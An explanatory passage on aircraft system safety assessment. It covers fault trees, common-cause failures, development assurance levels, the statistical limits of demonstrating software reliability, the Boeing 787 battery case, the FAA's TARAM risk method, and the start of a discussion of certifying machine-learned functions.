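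The basic failures at the bottom of the tree often come from a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work upwards from each part, asking how it could fail and what effects would follow. According to the FAA, nobody can do this exhaustively for every component in modern microelectronics. Engineers therefore often analyse what a unit does instead of what it contains. They can make up for the lost detail with a cautious assumption, such as that every failure of the unit causes the condition under study.

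The S18's brakes show how a budget works. Loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected takeoff is hazardous and arises only in short phases, so its target is 10⁻⁷ per flight. The tree below is a simplification, and its probabilities per flight are invented:

- Loss of all wheel braking (OR): 10⁻⁷
  - Both circuits fail separately (AND): 2 × 10⁻⁸
    - Normal circuit fails (OR): 10⁻⁴
      - Main hydraulic supply fails: 5 × 10⁻⁵
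      - Brake computer fails: 3 × 10⁻⁵
      - Valves or pipes fail: 2 × 10⁻⁵
    - Second circuit fails (OR): about 2 × 10⁻⁴
      - Pedal-operated valves or their pipes fail: 2 × 10⁻⁴
      - No pressure (AND): 10⁻⁶
        - Second pump fails: 10⁻³
        - Precharged tank is empty: 10⁻³
  - One shared cause disables both circuits: 5 × 10⁻⁸
  - Reserve for causes not yet identified: 3 × 10⁻⁸

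A single circuit would have to meet the target of 10⁻⁷. With two circuits, each can fail about once in several thousand flights, a rate ordinary components can meet. The figure for the tank also depends on how often someone checks it, since it could stay empty for many flights before anyone needed it.

Engineers then list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures enough to cause the condition. This tree has seven, apart from the reserve. The shared cause forms a set by itself. Failure of the pedal-operated valves or pipes forms a pair with each of the three failures in the normal circuit. The other three sets each combine one failure in the normal circuit with a failed pump and an empty tank. The pairs together contribute 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the triples only about 10⁻¹⁰, so a better pump would barely change the total probability.

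The cut sets also show which promised probabilities affect the total most. If the computer's supplier could promise only 10⁻⁴ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of both circuits failing separately would rise to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸, and the reserve would cover the increase. If the shared cause proved three times as likely as planned, the total excluding the reserve would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The manufacturer would then have to redesign the brakes or rely on the FAA's tolerance for figures "on the order of" the target.

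### No single failure may cause a catastrophe

For catastrophic failure conditions, a design has to meet a second requirement, separate from the probability target. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single element, component or connection could fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure the result is not catastrophic.

In the S18, uncommanded braking of all the wheels after the decision speed is catastrophic. Suppose that one fault in the brake computer could cause it, and that the supplier calculated the fault's probability as 10⁻¹² per flight hour. This is a thousand times lower than the target of 10⁻⁹, but the design still fails because no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however improbable the fault is. The designer would have to add protection, such as an independent monitor that must agree with the computer before pressure reaches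 the brakes. The two-part design would also have to meet the 10⁻⁹ target.

The rule protects against mistakes in the calculation. Nobody can observe a rate of 10⁻¹², so it has to come from a model, and the model covers only the kinds of failure that engineers thought of. The FAA says that analyses of individual parts usually identify just the dominant kinds. Its example of an obscure kind is an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which can stop the monitor from detecting a fault. If a design can survive the loss of any one part, it can survive many losses that nobody foresaw.

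A manufacturer may disregard a failure only if any experienced person would agree that it would not happen, and may not use probabilities to argue this. For most structural parts inside a system, meeting the rules on fatigue and damage is not enough to disregard their failure, because they could break for other reasons.

The FAA also makes some allowance for single failures that are dangerous only in very rare circumstances. Its accepted figure for a cargo compartment fire is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. A fire protection system without a backup can therefore be acceptable if any single failure that disables it meets the criteria for a major failure condition. If the protection had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unavailable, independently of any fire, an unprotected fire would occur at a rate of 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ per flight hour.

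### How a shared cause defeats redundancy

The FAA defines a single failure to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If two computers share an unprotected power supply, the loss of both may therefore count as a single failure.

Independence matters because even a small share of common failures can make a system miss its target. Suppose that two channels each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁵, that losing both is catastrophic, and that the target for catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹. If the channels fail independently, the probability of losing both is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the target. If 1% of one channel's failures also take down the other, the probability of losing both this way is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷, which is a thousand times the figure for independent channels and a hundred times the target.

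Better or more numerous channels do not solve the problem if the shared cause remains:

| Design | All channels fail, if independent | All channels fail, if 1% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels at 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Two channels at 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | About 10⁻⁸ |
| Three channels at 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10⁻⁷ |

To bring the original pair's failure probability close to 10⁻⁹, engineers would have to ensure that only about one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause. They can seldom measure a proportion that small, so they look for shared causes and remove them.

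### Checking that failures are independent

Aircraft manufacturers look for shared causes of failure with three analyses, each with a different starting point. Zonal safety analysis starts from a physical region of the aircraft. Engineers examine everything installed there, including equipment from unrelated systems, and ask whether one item could damage another or whether a mechanic could disturb both. The FAA also wants them to consider how different installers might route and support cables and how much clearance they might leave. On the S18, engineers might find that the pipes of both brake circuits run side by side through the same wheel bay.

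Particular risk analysis starts from an event outside the systems concerned, such as a fire, a fluid leak, a lightning strike, a bird strike or a burst tyre. Engineers trace everything the event could damage at the same time. For the S18, they might find that a fragment of a burst tyre could cut the pipes of both circuits. Moving one set of pipes behind a structural beam could reduce that risk far more than buying better pipes.

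Common mode analysis starts from the fault tree. For each AND gate, engineers check whether the failures below it are independent. They consider errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance, as well as the environment. Two valves of the same model could have the same faulty seal, and a mechanic who misread the manual could fit both incorrectly. Safety devices can also be a shared cause of failure, and the FAA lists overheating protection that disconnects more than one unit as an example.

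United Airlines Flight 232 shows how an outside event can disable several backup systems at once. The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems for its flight controls. In July 1989, the fan disk of its tail engine broke apart, and the damage drained all three. The crew steered towards Sioux City, Iowa, by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, but more than 100 people died in the crash landing. Multiplying the failure rates of the three hydraulic systems would have given a tiny probability of losing them all, without accounting for an engine failure that could disable them together.

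All three analyses depend mainly on inspection and judgment. They can reveal a shared cause but cannot rule out others. The resulting probability is therefore least certain in its treatment of shared causes, which matters most because a small overlooked dependence can outweigh every other term in the fault tree.

### Why design errors have no failure rate

Fault trees work well for parts that wear out or break. Over years of flight, the seals in thousands of similar pumps fail at a fairly steady rate, and engineers can use that rate for the next pump. Design errors do not follow a steady rate like this. The FAA treats them as a separate category because an error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

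A software error is present in every copy from the first day, and it produces the same failure whenever the program is in the same state with the same inputs. The failure rate therefore depends on how often flights produce those circumstances. Engineers cannot estimate that frequency for an error they have not found, and they would normally correct one they had. Testing can expose errors, but it cannot practically establish a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. The materials in complex electronic chips fail at random, at a rate engineers can estimate, but the chips' logic can also contain design errors whose failure rate, like that of software errors, they cannot estimate.

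Duplicating the equipment does not help either, because if two identical computers run the same program on the same inputs, a design error affects both. The shared proportion is then 100% instead of 1%. Having different teams write the programs helps, but less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs, written separately to one specification, through a million tests. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict, partly because different programmers struggled with the same parts of the problem.

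Engineers can find the errors in a simple system by testing every state or inspecting the design thoroughly. The FAA says that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests. It accepts development assurance instead, which is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

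### Development assurance levels

The amount of work depends on a development assurance level, from A (most rigorous) to E (least). The worst failure condition that an error could cause determines the level. For example, loss of all braking on the S18 is hazardous and would require level B. But an error in the brake computer could also apply all the brakes after the decision speed, which is catastrophic, so the computer's software needs level A unless there is further protection.

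For software, the level determines how many objectives a team must meet in DO-178C, the airborne software standard from RTCA, an aviation standards body. A related standard, DO-254, covers complex electronic hardware.

| Worst failure condition | Level | DO-178C objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
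| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | 0 |

The largest increase in objectives is from level D to level C. At level D, the team mainly has to show that the software meets its high-level requirements, while level C also requires it to check the detailed design and the code. Level A adds only two objectives to level B, but it requires independent checks on twelve more objectives than level B does, meaning checks by someone other than the person who produced the work.

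At stricter levels, the standard also requires tests to exercise the code more thoroughly. Suppose the brake software opens a valve only if the pilot is pressing the pedal, the aircraft is on the ground and the wheel is not skidding. At level C, tests must execute every statement, and one test with all three conditions true would execute the instruction to open the valve. At level B, tests must also make every decision come out both true and false, so the team could add a test with the pedal released.

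Those two tests would not reveal that a programmer had forgotten the skidding condition. Level A requires the team to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Four tests are enough here, one with all three conditions true and one with each condition false in turn. The test with a skidding wheel would expose the mistake. Testing every combination would take eight tests for three conditions and more than a million for twenty. The level A method could cover a similar decision with twenty conditions in 21 tests.

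### Lower levels for independent parts

Level A work is expensive, and the SAE practice ARP4754 lets a manufacturer reduce it if no single design error can cause the failure condition. Engineers identify the functions or items that would all have to contain an error for the condition to occur. ARP4754 calls these the members of a functional failure set, which is like a minimal cut set but consists of possible errors instead of breakdowns.

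Under the 2010 edition, ARP4754A, if a catastrophic condition requires errors in at least two independent members, the manufacturer can develop one member to level A and the others to the level required for their own effects, but no lower than C. Alternatively, it can develop two members to level B, again with any others no lower than C. For a hazardous condition, the options are one member at B or two at C, with any others no lower than D. Adding more members does not permit further reductions.

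The S18's computer and its monitor could therefore both be developed to level B. The manufacturer would have to show that they do different jobs, so that one mistaken requirement is unlikely to affect both, and that their designs differ. For example, the monitor might compare pedal position with brake pressure, using another team's software on another kind of processor. If both programs ran on one processor, an error in that processor could defeat both, so the processor would need level A.

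The rule that two Level B components can replace one Level A component comes from engineering judgment, since the levels have no probabilities to multiply. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate teams can make related mistakes, which is a reason for caution. The minimum levels for the other components limit how far a manufacturer can rely on independence.

The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) asks applicants to propose the levels in their certification plan, justify them and obtain the agency's agreement. For small aeroplanes, applicants may not use ARP4754A to assign lower levels than those in the FAA's separate guidance for that category.

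### Whether rigour can replace a failure rate

Critics of development assurance object that a careful process is not evidence of a failure rate. Two teams can meet all 71 objectives and leave different numbers of errors in their programs, and nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The objection also applies to the totals in an SSA. Analysts normally enter failure rates for hardware, but for software they record that the team met the objectives for its level. The sum therefore has no term for software errors, which is equivalent to setting their probability to zero.

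RTCA's DO-178C concedes that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, and that analysts cannot use levels the way they use hardware failure rates. Defenders of the method reply that it controls errors that no rate can describe. Inventing a number for unknown errors would make the total look complete without making the aircraft safer. Reviewing requirements and testing code can find actual errors, and the levels direct the most effort where an error would do the most harm.

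The reply is a good argument for requiring the work, but it does not show that the aircraft meets the numerical target when software errors are included. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is therefore best read as the probability of random failures, assuming that development assurance has dealt with the errors. That assumption depends partly on the requirements being right, because software that follows a mistaken requirement can still pass its tests. The FAA expects developers to validate that requirements are complete and correct and to check the design against them, but validation relies on people noticing what is missing. A catastrophic condition wrongly rated as major could also leave the software at level C.

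### The 2023 edition of ARP4754

In December 2023, SAE International replaced ARP4754A with ARP4754B, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*. *ARP4754B Explained*, the most detailed account of the differences, comes from Jama Software, which sells software for tracking requirements. It reports that the main principles are unchanged, but that the detailed method for assigning levels has moved to the companion safety assessment practice, ARP4761A. A manufacturer that wants lower levels for independent parts now has to keep its case consistent across both documents.

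The new edition also puts more emphasis on unintended behaviour. Developers must plan tests for conditions such as out-of-range values, electrical noise on data lines and interruptions to the power supply. They have more freedom in how they check requirements and designs. When they modify an existing aircraft, they must document the effects of the change and classify each element as new, modified, affected, or neither modified nor affected.

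The FAA's 2011 circular on development assurance, which the agency still lists as active, names ARP4754A and does not formally recognise ARP4754B. However, in its 2024 circular on system safety, the FAA refers to ARP4754 without an edition letter and asks readers to use the latest version. Jama Software reports that two 2026 FAA lists of certification issues describe the 2011 circular as addressing the "required aspects of ARP4754B", but this statement appears within a single item about flight-deck failures, so it is weaker than a general endorsement.

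EASA has gone further in *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), which covers large aeroplanes among other products and cites ARP4754B and its European equivalent, ED-79B, as examples of a structured approach. But the document is a certification memorandum, issued for information, and Jama Software notes that such memoranda are not formally adopted means of compliance. It also excludes the safety assessment process, so it may offer little help with the method for assigning levels that moved to ARP4761A. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026) announced a notice clarifying parts of ED-79B that readers might misinterpret. Before development starts, a manufacturer seeking both US and European approval for an airliner still needs to agree with each authority on which edition to follow.

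## Checking the predictions against testing and service records

The most important predictions in a system safety assessment are the hardest to check. A manufacturer that calculates a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition expects never to see it happen. But if the true figure were 10⁻⁸, ten times the target, the failure would still have a better than even chance of never occurring in 60 million hours of flight across the fleet.

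### How long a clean record must be

Engineers can work out how much failure-free operation would support a given target. Suppose that a condition occurs at a constant rate of λ per flight hour. The chance of avoiding it for one hour is 1 − λ. The chance of avoiding it for t hours is (1 − λ)ᵗ, which is almost exactly e^(−λt) when λ is small. A long clean record is evidence against a high rate, because a high rate would probably have produced a failure by then. For 95% confidence that the rate is below the target, the record must be so long that a system at the target rate would have at most a 5% chance of matching it:

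e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05, so λt ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3, and t ≥ 3 ÷ λ

The required number of failure-free hours is therefore about 3 divided by the target. For the example fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, this gives:

| Severity class | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Hours per aircraft in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 300 |
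| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 30,000, half its life |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3 million, or 50 times its life |

A flight-test programme before certification usually lasts a few thousand hours, which is enough to check the figure for a minor condition. Even the service record of a very successful type is too short to check the figure for a catastrophic one. By 2013, the Airbus A320 family had made about 80 million flights averaging a little under two hours, or about 150 million hours in total. If a condition had never occurred in that time, the record would support an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on its rate, twenty times the target.

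The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by researchers at RAND, a policy institute, that the cars would need 275 million miles of test driving to show a rate of about 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate equals the target, it has only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate must be about 28 times lower than the target. If one failure occurs, the total hours needed rise from 3 divided by the target to about 4.7 divided by the target. The hours also count only if the conditions resembled those of future service, someone would have noticed a failure, and the design stayed the same, so strictly a software update restarts the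 count.

If a system misses its target, a test at 95% confidence has at most a 5% chance of passing it. This does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of meeting its target, because that probability also depends on what engineers had reason to believe about the system before the test.

### Why testing falls short for software

For hardware, engineers can avoid the bound by measuring each part's failure rate and combining the rates in a fault tree. They cannot do this for software because they cannot assign a failure rate to design errors they have not found.

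In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test the finished program instead. They apply the same exponential formula as above to the program's failures, because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, engineers testing ten copies would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

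Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to make a program reliable enough by correcting each error as it appears. They projected forward the improvement seen in an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to below 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 corrections, but the last error would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last error ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

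Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the errors that cause failures most often first, so later errors take longer to find and correcting them improves the program less.

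Running tests faster than real time helps mainly with slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to about 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Computers have become much cheaper since Butler and Finelli wrote, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. They question whether engineers can fully trust the simulation and the program that checks its outputs. If the checking program misses one kind of failure, even a billion simulated hours will not reveal it.

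In the 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, the observer should put the chance of a further t failure-free hours at t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). If the two periods are equal, the chance is one half, so a billion failure-free hours would justify only even odds of another billion.

An observer could form a better opinion from other evidence, such as the developer's track record, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it would be strong enough. If a company's method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, similar reasoning still leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next one misses its target. This also assumes that the new program is like the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches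 a formal description, but not that the description matches the real world.

One of their recommendations is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, which did not allow assessors to assume that a safety-critical program failed less than once in 10,000 demands. If the plant needed more reliability than that, separate safety mechanisms had to provide it.

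Some engineers have instead concluded from the paper that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right to certify software on the quality of its development, without any failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this in 2011. They pointed out that choosing between two sets of development practices still means judging which will lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. Omitting the probability from the certification documents therefore does not remove the uncertainty, although their argument does not make the probability easier to measure. They also denied having set a numerical limit for all software, because the claim that evidence can support depends on the system and on the confidence required.

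### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference updates a prior belief as evidence arrives. Here it requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which no expert can justify in detail. Researchers at the Centre for Software Reliability in London developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the chance of an accident per flight is at most 10⁻⁵. The calculation then considers every prior that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic result.

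Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much a little doubt matters. Suppose that an assessor is 99% sure that the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight is at most 10⁻⁹, and is certain that it is no worse than 10⁻³. The upper bound on the chance of an accident on the next flight is then:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This bound is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Raising confidence in the claim from 99% to 99.9% would cut the bound to about 10⁻⁶, while lowering the claimed figure to 10⁻¹² would barely change it. For a new system, an engineer can therefore do more good by looking for mistakes in the assessment than by calculating a smaller number.

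Safe operation then gradually lowers the bound. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80% confident that the accident probability is at most 10⁻⁵ per mission and has no other information. After 1,000 accident-free missions, the assessor can support a bound of 10⁻⁴. Applying the same method to 10,000 accident-free missions gives a bound of just under 2 × 10⁻⁵. The bound can approach 10⁻⁵ but never go below it, because the assessor never claimed a lower probability.

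If the claim is wrong, the most pessimistic failure rate to assume is one low enough to have escaped notice so far but high enough to threaten the next flights. A very high rate would have caused an accident early on, so a clean record soon rules it out, while a very low rate would do little harm. The assumed rate therefore has to change as the accident-free record grows.

An assessor may also have grounds to believe that a simple, thoroughly checked program contains no dangerous errors. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how much this belief can raise confidence in future operation. If the assessor gives the belief a probability of only 50%, and a fleet of constant size then operates for a year without a failure, the chance of another failure-free year is above 80%, even on the most pessimistic assumptions. If the assessor starts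 at 90%, the chance is above 95%. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who had no prior opinion, could give another failure-free year only a 50% chance.

Strigini and Povyakalo argue that 90% confidence in the absence of catastrophic errors would satisfy the regulators' verbal definition, which requires that no catastrophic failure be expected during the life of the aircraft type. But they doubt that the public would accept a 10% chance of errors that could cause a failure on one flight in a hundred. The manufacturer would also need evidence that any remaining errors rarely cause a failure, though this evidence could be far weaker than what is needed to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

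These results support introducing a new aircraft type slowly. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how confidence in an aircraft could build up in stages. Certification would require only enough confidence for about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without failure would then help to justify the next six months with a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this into a method for keeping risk acceptable while any new type of system is introduced, although the first passengers on a new aircraft still fly when the evidence is weakest.

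Experience may also transfer poorly when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new operating area. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, conservative confidence in the vehicle is 84.4% if the record from the old area is ignored. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it only to about 89.9%, and further scenarios from there add progressively less.

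The method is conservative only about what the assessor left unstated. If the stated 80% is too high, the result will be too optimistic. Many of the calculations also treat each flight or demand as independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025) note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that small departures from this assumption can change the results significantly. Failures could cluster, for instance, when an airline moves to a region with unusual weather.

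### The Boeing 787 batteries

The Boeing 787 provided an unusually quick test of a failure prediction. It was the first airliner to use large lithium-ion batteries for its main and auxiliary power units. During certification, Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, a rate below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, smoke from a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 forced the crew to make an emergency landing in Takamatsu, Japan. According to the NTSB, the 787 fleet had by then flown fewer than 100,000 hours.

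At the predicted rate, the expected number of events in 100,000 hours is 0.01, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 20,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The observed rate was at least 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 200 times the prediction. Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is about 24 times the prediction.

The main mistake was assuming that a short circuit inside one of a battery's eight cells would make that cell release smoke but would not set off its neighbours. Boeing had concluded this from tests that included driving a nail into a cell. In the Boston battery, the heat spread from cell to cell. In its 2014 report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission during certification. More accurate failure rates for the parts would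 not have helped, because the assessment had ruled out the failure spreading between cells.

The FAA grounded US-operated 787s on 16 January 2013, and other authorities did the same. In April, it approved a redesign with more insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. The enclosure contains a battery fire whatever started it, so it would work even if investigators never found the cause of the short circuits. A year after the grounding, a cell in another 787 battery vented at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the damage stayed inside the enclosure.

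The NTSB also recommended that the FAA change certification by giving its engineers written guidance and training, so that manufacturers would identify and justify the assumptions, data and methods behind assessments of new technology. The FAA says its 2024 rule addresses this recommendation, and the accompanying circular contains the guidance. Even with better documentation of the 787's batteries, someone would still have had to doubt a conclusion that test evidence appeared to support.

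The 787 and the 737 MAX are well known because their assessments went wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often assessments go wrong. Researchers would need to compare predicted and observed failure rates across many systems, including the uneventful ones. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong and by how much. For software, Strigini and Povyakalo reported in 2013 that nobody had systematically collected failure probabilities from comparable products. Without such data, an assessor has little basis for claiming 99% confidence in a calculation rather than 90%. In Bishop and colleagues' first example, that choice changes the accident bound tenfold.

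### What the accident record supports

Airliners have a very good overall safety record. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million jet and turboprop flights in 2024. That is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, or slightly below 10⁻⁷ per hour if flights average about two hours. The British authority's original allowance for severe accidents caused by aircraft systems was 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the total would have stayed within the allowance even if system failures had caused every fatal accident that year, which they did not. However, the count varies a good deal from year to year, and 2023 had only one fatal accident.

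An acceptable total failure rate cannot confirm the individual predictions behind it. Suppose that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each predicted to be at the limit of 10⁻⁹, for a total of 10⁻⁷. If one were really at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the other 99 were at half the limit, the total would be almost the same, so the accident statistics would not reveal that one prediction was wrong by a factor of fifty. The accident record also depends on maintenance, pilot training and air traffic control, so it supports the whole practice and not the calculations alone.

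John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues in his book *Rational Accidents* that the calculations contribute much less than regulators imply. Every test and model depends on judgments about how well it represents real flight. Some of those judgments will be wrong even when competent people make them carefully, and when the target is 10⁻⁹, a single wrong judgment can outweigh everything in the calculation. Downer calls the resulting disasters rational accidents because they can happen without anyone being negligent.

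Downer attributes the good record to manufacturers changing their designs slowly. Most new airliners closely resemble earlier ones, which have flown tens of millions of hours. When something fails, investigators find out why, and manufacturers correct it across the fleet and in later designs. Airliners became safe through decades of such corrections, some made after fatal crashes. If he is right, builders of a technology with few copies, short experience or rapidly changing designs cannot match aviation's reliability by copying its calculations. He applies this argument to nuclear reactors in particular.

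The 787 fits Downer's account well, since the prediction failed on a part with little history in airliners. But service experience has a statistical limit similar to that of testing. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour can show up in a record of 60 million hours, but one at 10⁻⁹ probably won't. Engineers also have to judge whether experience with an old design applies to a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini's point that there is no measure of similarity holds here too. Analysis can also find dangers before anyone is hurt, such as two hydraulic pipes that run through the same wheel bay. Downer's case against treating the calculated number as a measurement is stronger than his case against doing the analysis.

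The FAA's guidance partly addresses this problem. Its 2024 circular presents the methods as a supplement to "the engineering and operational judgment that form the basis of any showing of compliance". The FAA also expects a fail-safe design, which combines the ban on catastrophic single failures with measures such as backup systems, physical separation, warnings and safety margins. On this view, a manufacturer does not need to prove 10⁻⁹ by observation, because the number is only one check on a design that should remain safe despite many mistakes in the calculation.

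This is a good defence of the certification process and close to what Downer says engineers actually do. But it does not justify quoting 10⁻⁹ as a system's known failure rate.

### When service experience contradicts a prediction

Service experience can disprove a prediction that a failure condition meets the catastrophic target far more quickly than it can confirm it. Confirmation at 95% confidence takes 3 billion flight hours without an occurrence. But a single occurrence in a type's first million hours is strong evidence against the prediction, because a condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring by then. Regulators therefore watch for incidents and near misses as well as accidents, and then have to decide how urgently to act and whether the fleet can keep flying in the meantime.

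For airliners, the FAA bases this decision partly on its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which it introduced in 2011. Certification analysts check whether a design meets its target, while TARAM analysts estimate how much harm a problem that has already appeared will do if nobody corrects it. In simplified form, they multiply the affected aircraft's remaining flight hours by the rate of the problem, the chance that it leads to an accident, and the number of people likely to die in one.

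Suppose that a valve has stuck twice in 2 million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, and that one sticking valve in 50 would cause a crash. If 500 aircraft each have 40,000 hours left, they will fly another 20 million hours, and the expected number of crashes is 20,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.02 = 0.4. If each crash would kill 120 people, the expected number of deaths is 48. Now suppose that replacing the valves takes two years, during which the fleet flies 3 million hours. The expected number of crashes in that time is 0.06, even if the new valves are perfect. The FAA has to decide whether to accept that risk, shorten the deadline, require inspections in the meantime or ground the aircraft. It can make its decision legally binding on operators by issuing an airworthiness directive.

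Analysts know fairly well how many aircraft will fly and for how many hours, but they often have to use judgment to estimate the chance that a problem leads to a crash, especially if it depends on the crew. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts used TARAM to estimate that the uncorrected fault would cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already issued a directive that told crews how to respond, and the agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

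Congress then asked for an independent review of TARAM, which the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in 2022. The reviewers called for a more systematic treatment of human performance and of uncertainty in the results. Both matter a great deal in the valve example. If one sticking valve in 10 would cause a crash, instead of one in 50, the expected number of crashes during the two-year replacement would be 0.3 instead of 0.06, and the case for grounding the fleet would be much stronger.

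## Applying the targets to machine-learned functions in aircraft

An engineer can usually take apart a stuck valve and find the cause, but a neural network may fail to detect a sign beside a taxiway even though the camera, computer and wiring all work and the program runs just as it did in testing. Engineers train such a network rather than writing it instruction by instruction. They collect thousands of example images with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match most of the examples. Anyone who wants to use a learned function like this on an aircraft has to decide what a probability target means for it.

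### Why learned functions fit the scheme badly

A learned function can give a wrong output even if everyone involved did their work correctly. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) traces this to three gaps between the trained function and the ideal one. The family of functions the engineers chose may not contain the ideal function. The training examples are only a sample of the inputs the function will receive in use. And the training procedure may not find the best parameters for those examples.

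Development assurance also works less well for machine-learned functions. For conventional software, it relies on tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) point out in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that nobody can do this for a network with millions of parameters, because the parameters are learned from data and no single one corresponds to a requirement.

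The error rate also depends on the inputs the network receives. Once trained, the network always gives the same output for the same image, so chance enters only through which images it receives. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines the failure probability as the combined probability of all the inputs that produce a wrong output. Suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in ordinary light and 20% when the sun is low. If the sun is low on 5% of occasions, the detector misses about 2% of signs overall. At an airport where the sun is low on 30% of occasions, it misses 6.7%.

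Errors also tend to come in runs. A camera takes many pictures of one sign as the aircraft approaches, and if glare hides the sign in one picture, it will probably hide it in the next. Taking repeated pictures therefore has the same weakness as duplicating hardware that shares a power supply, because a single cause can make all the copies fail.

### From a failure target to a model requirement

Pai, an engineer working at NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to turn a target for a failure condition into a requirement on a network. The example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A camera looks ahead, a network detects "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the crew before the aircraft enters a prohibited area. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai covers only the warning. The derivation has six steps:

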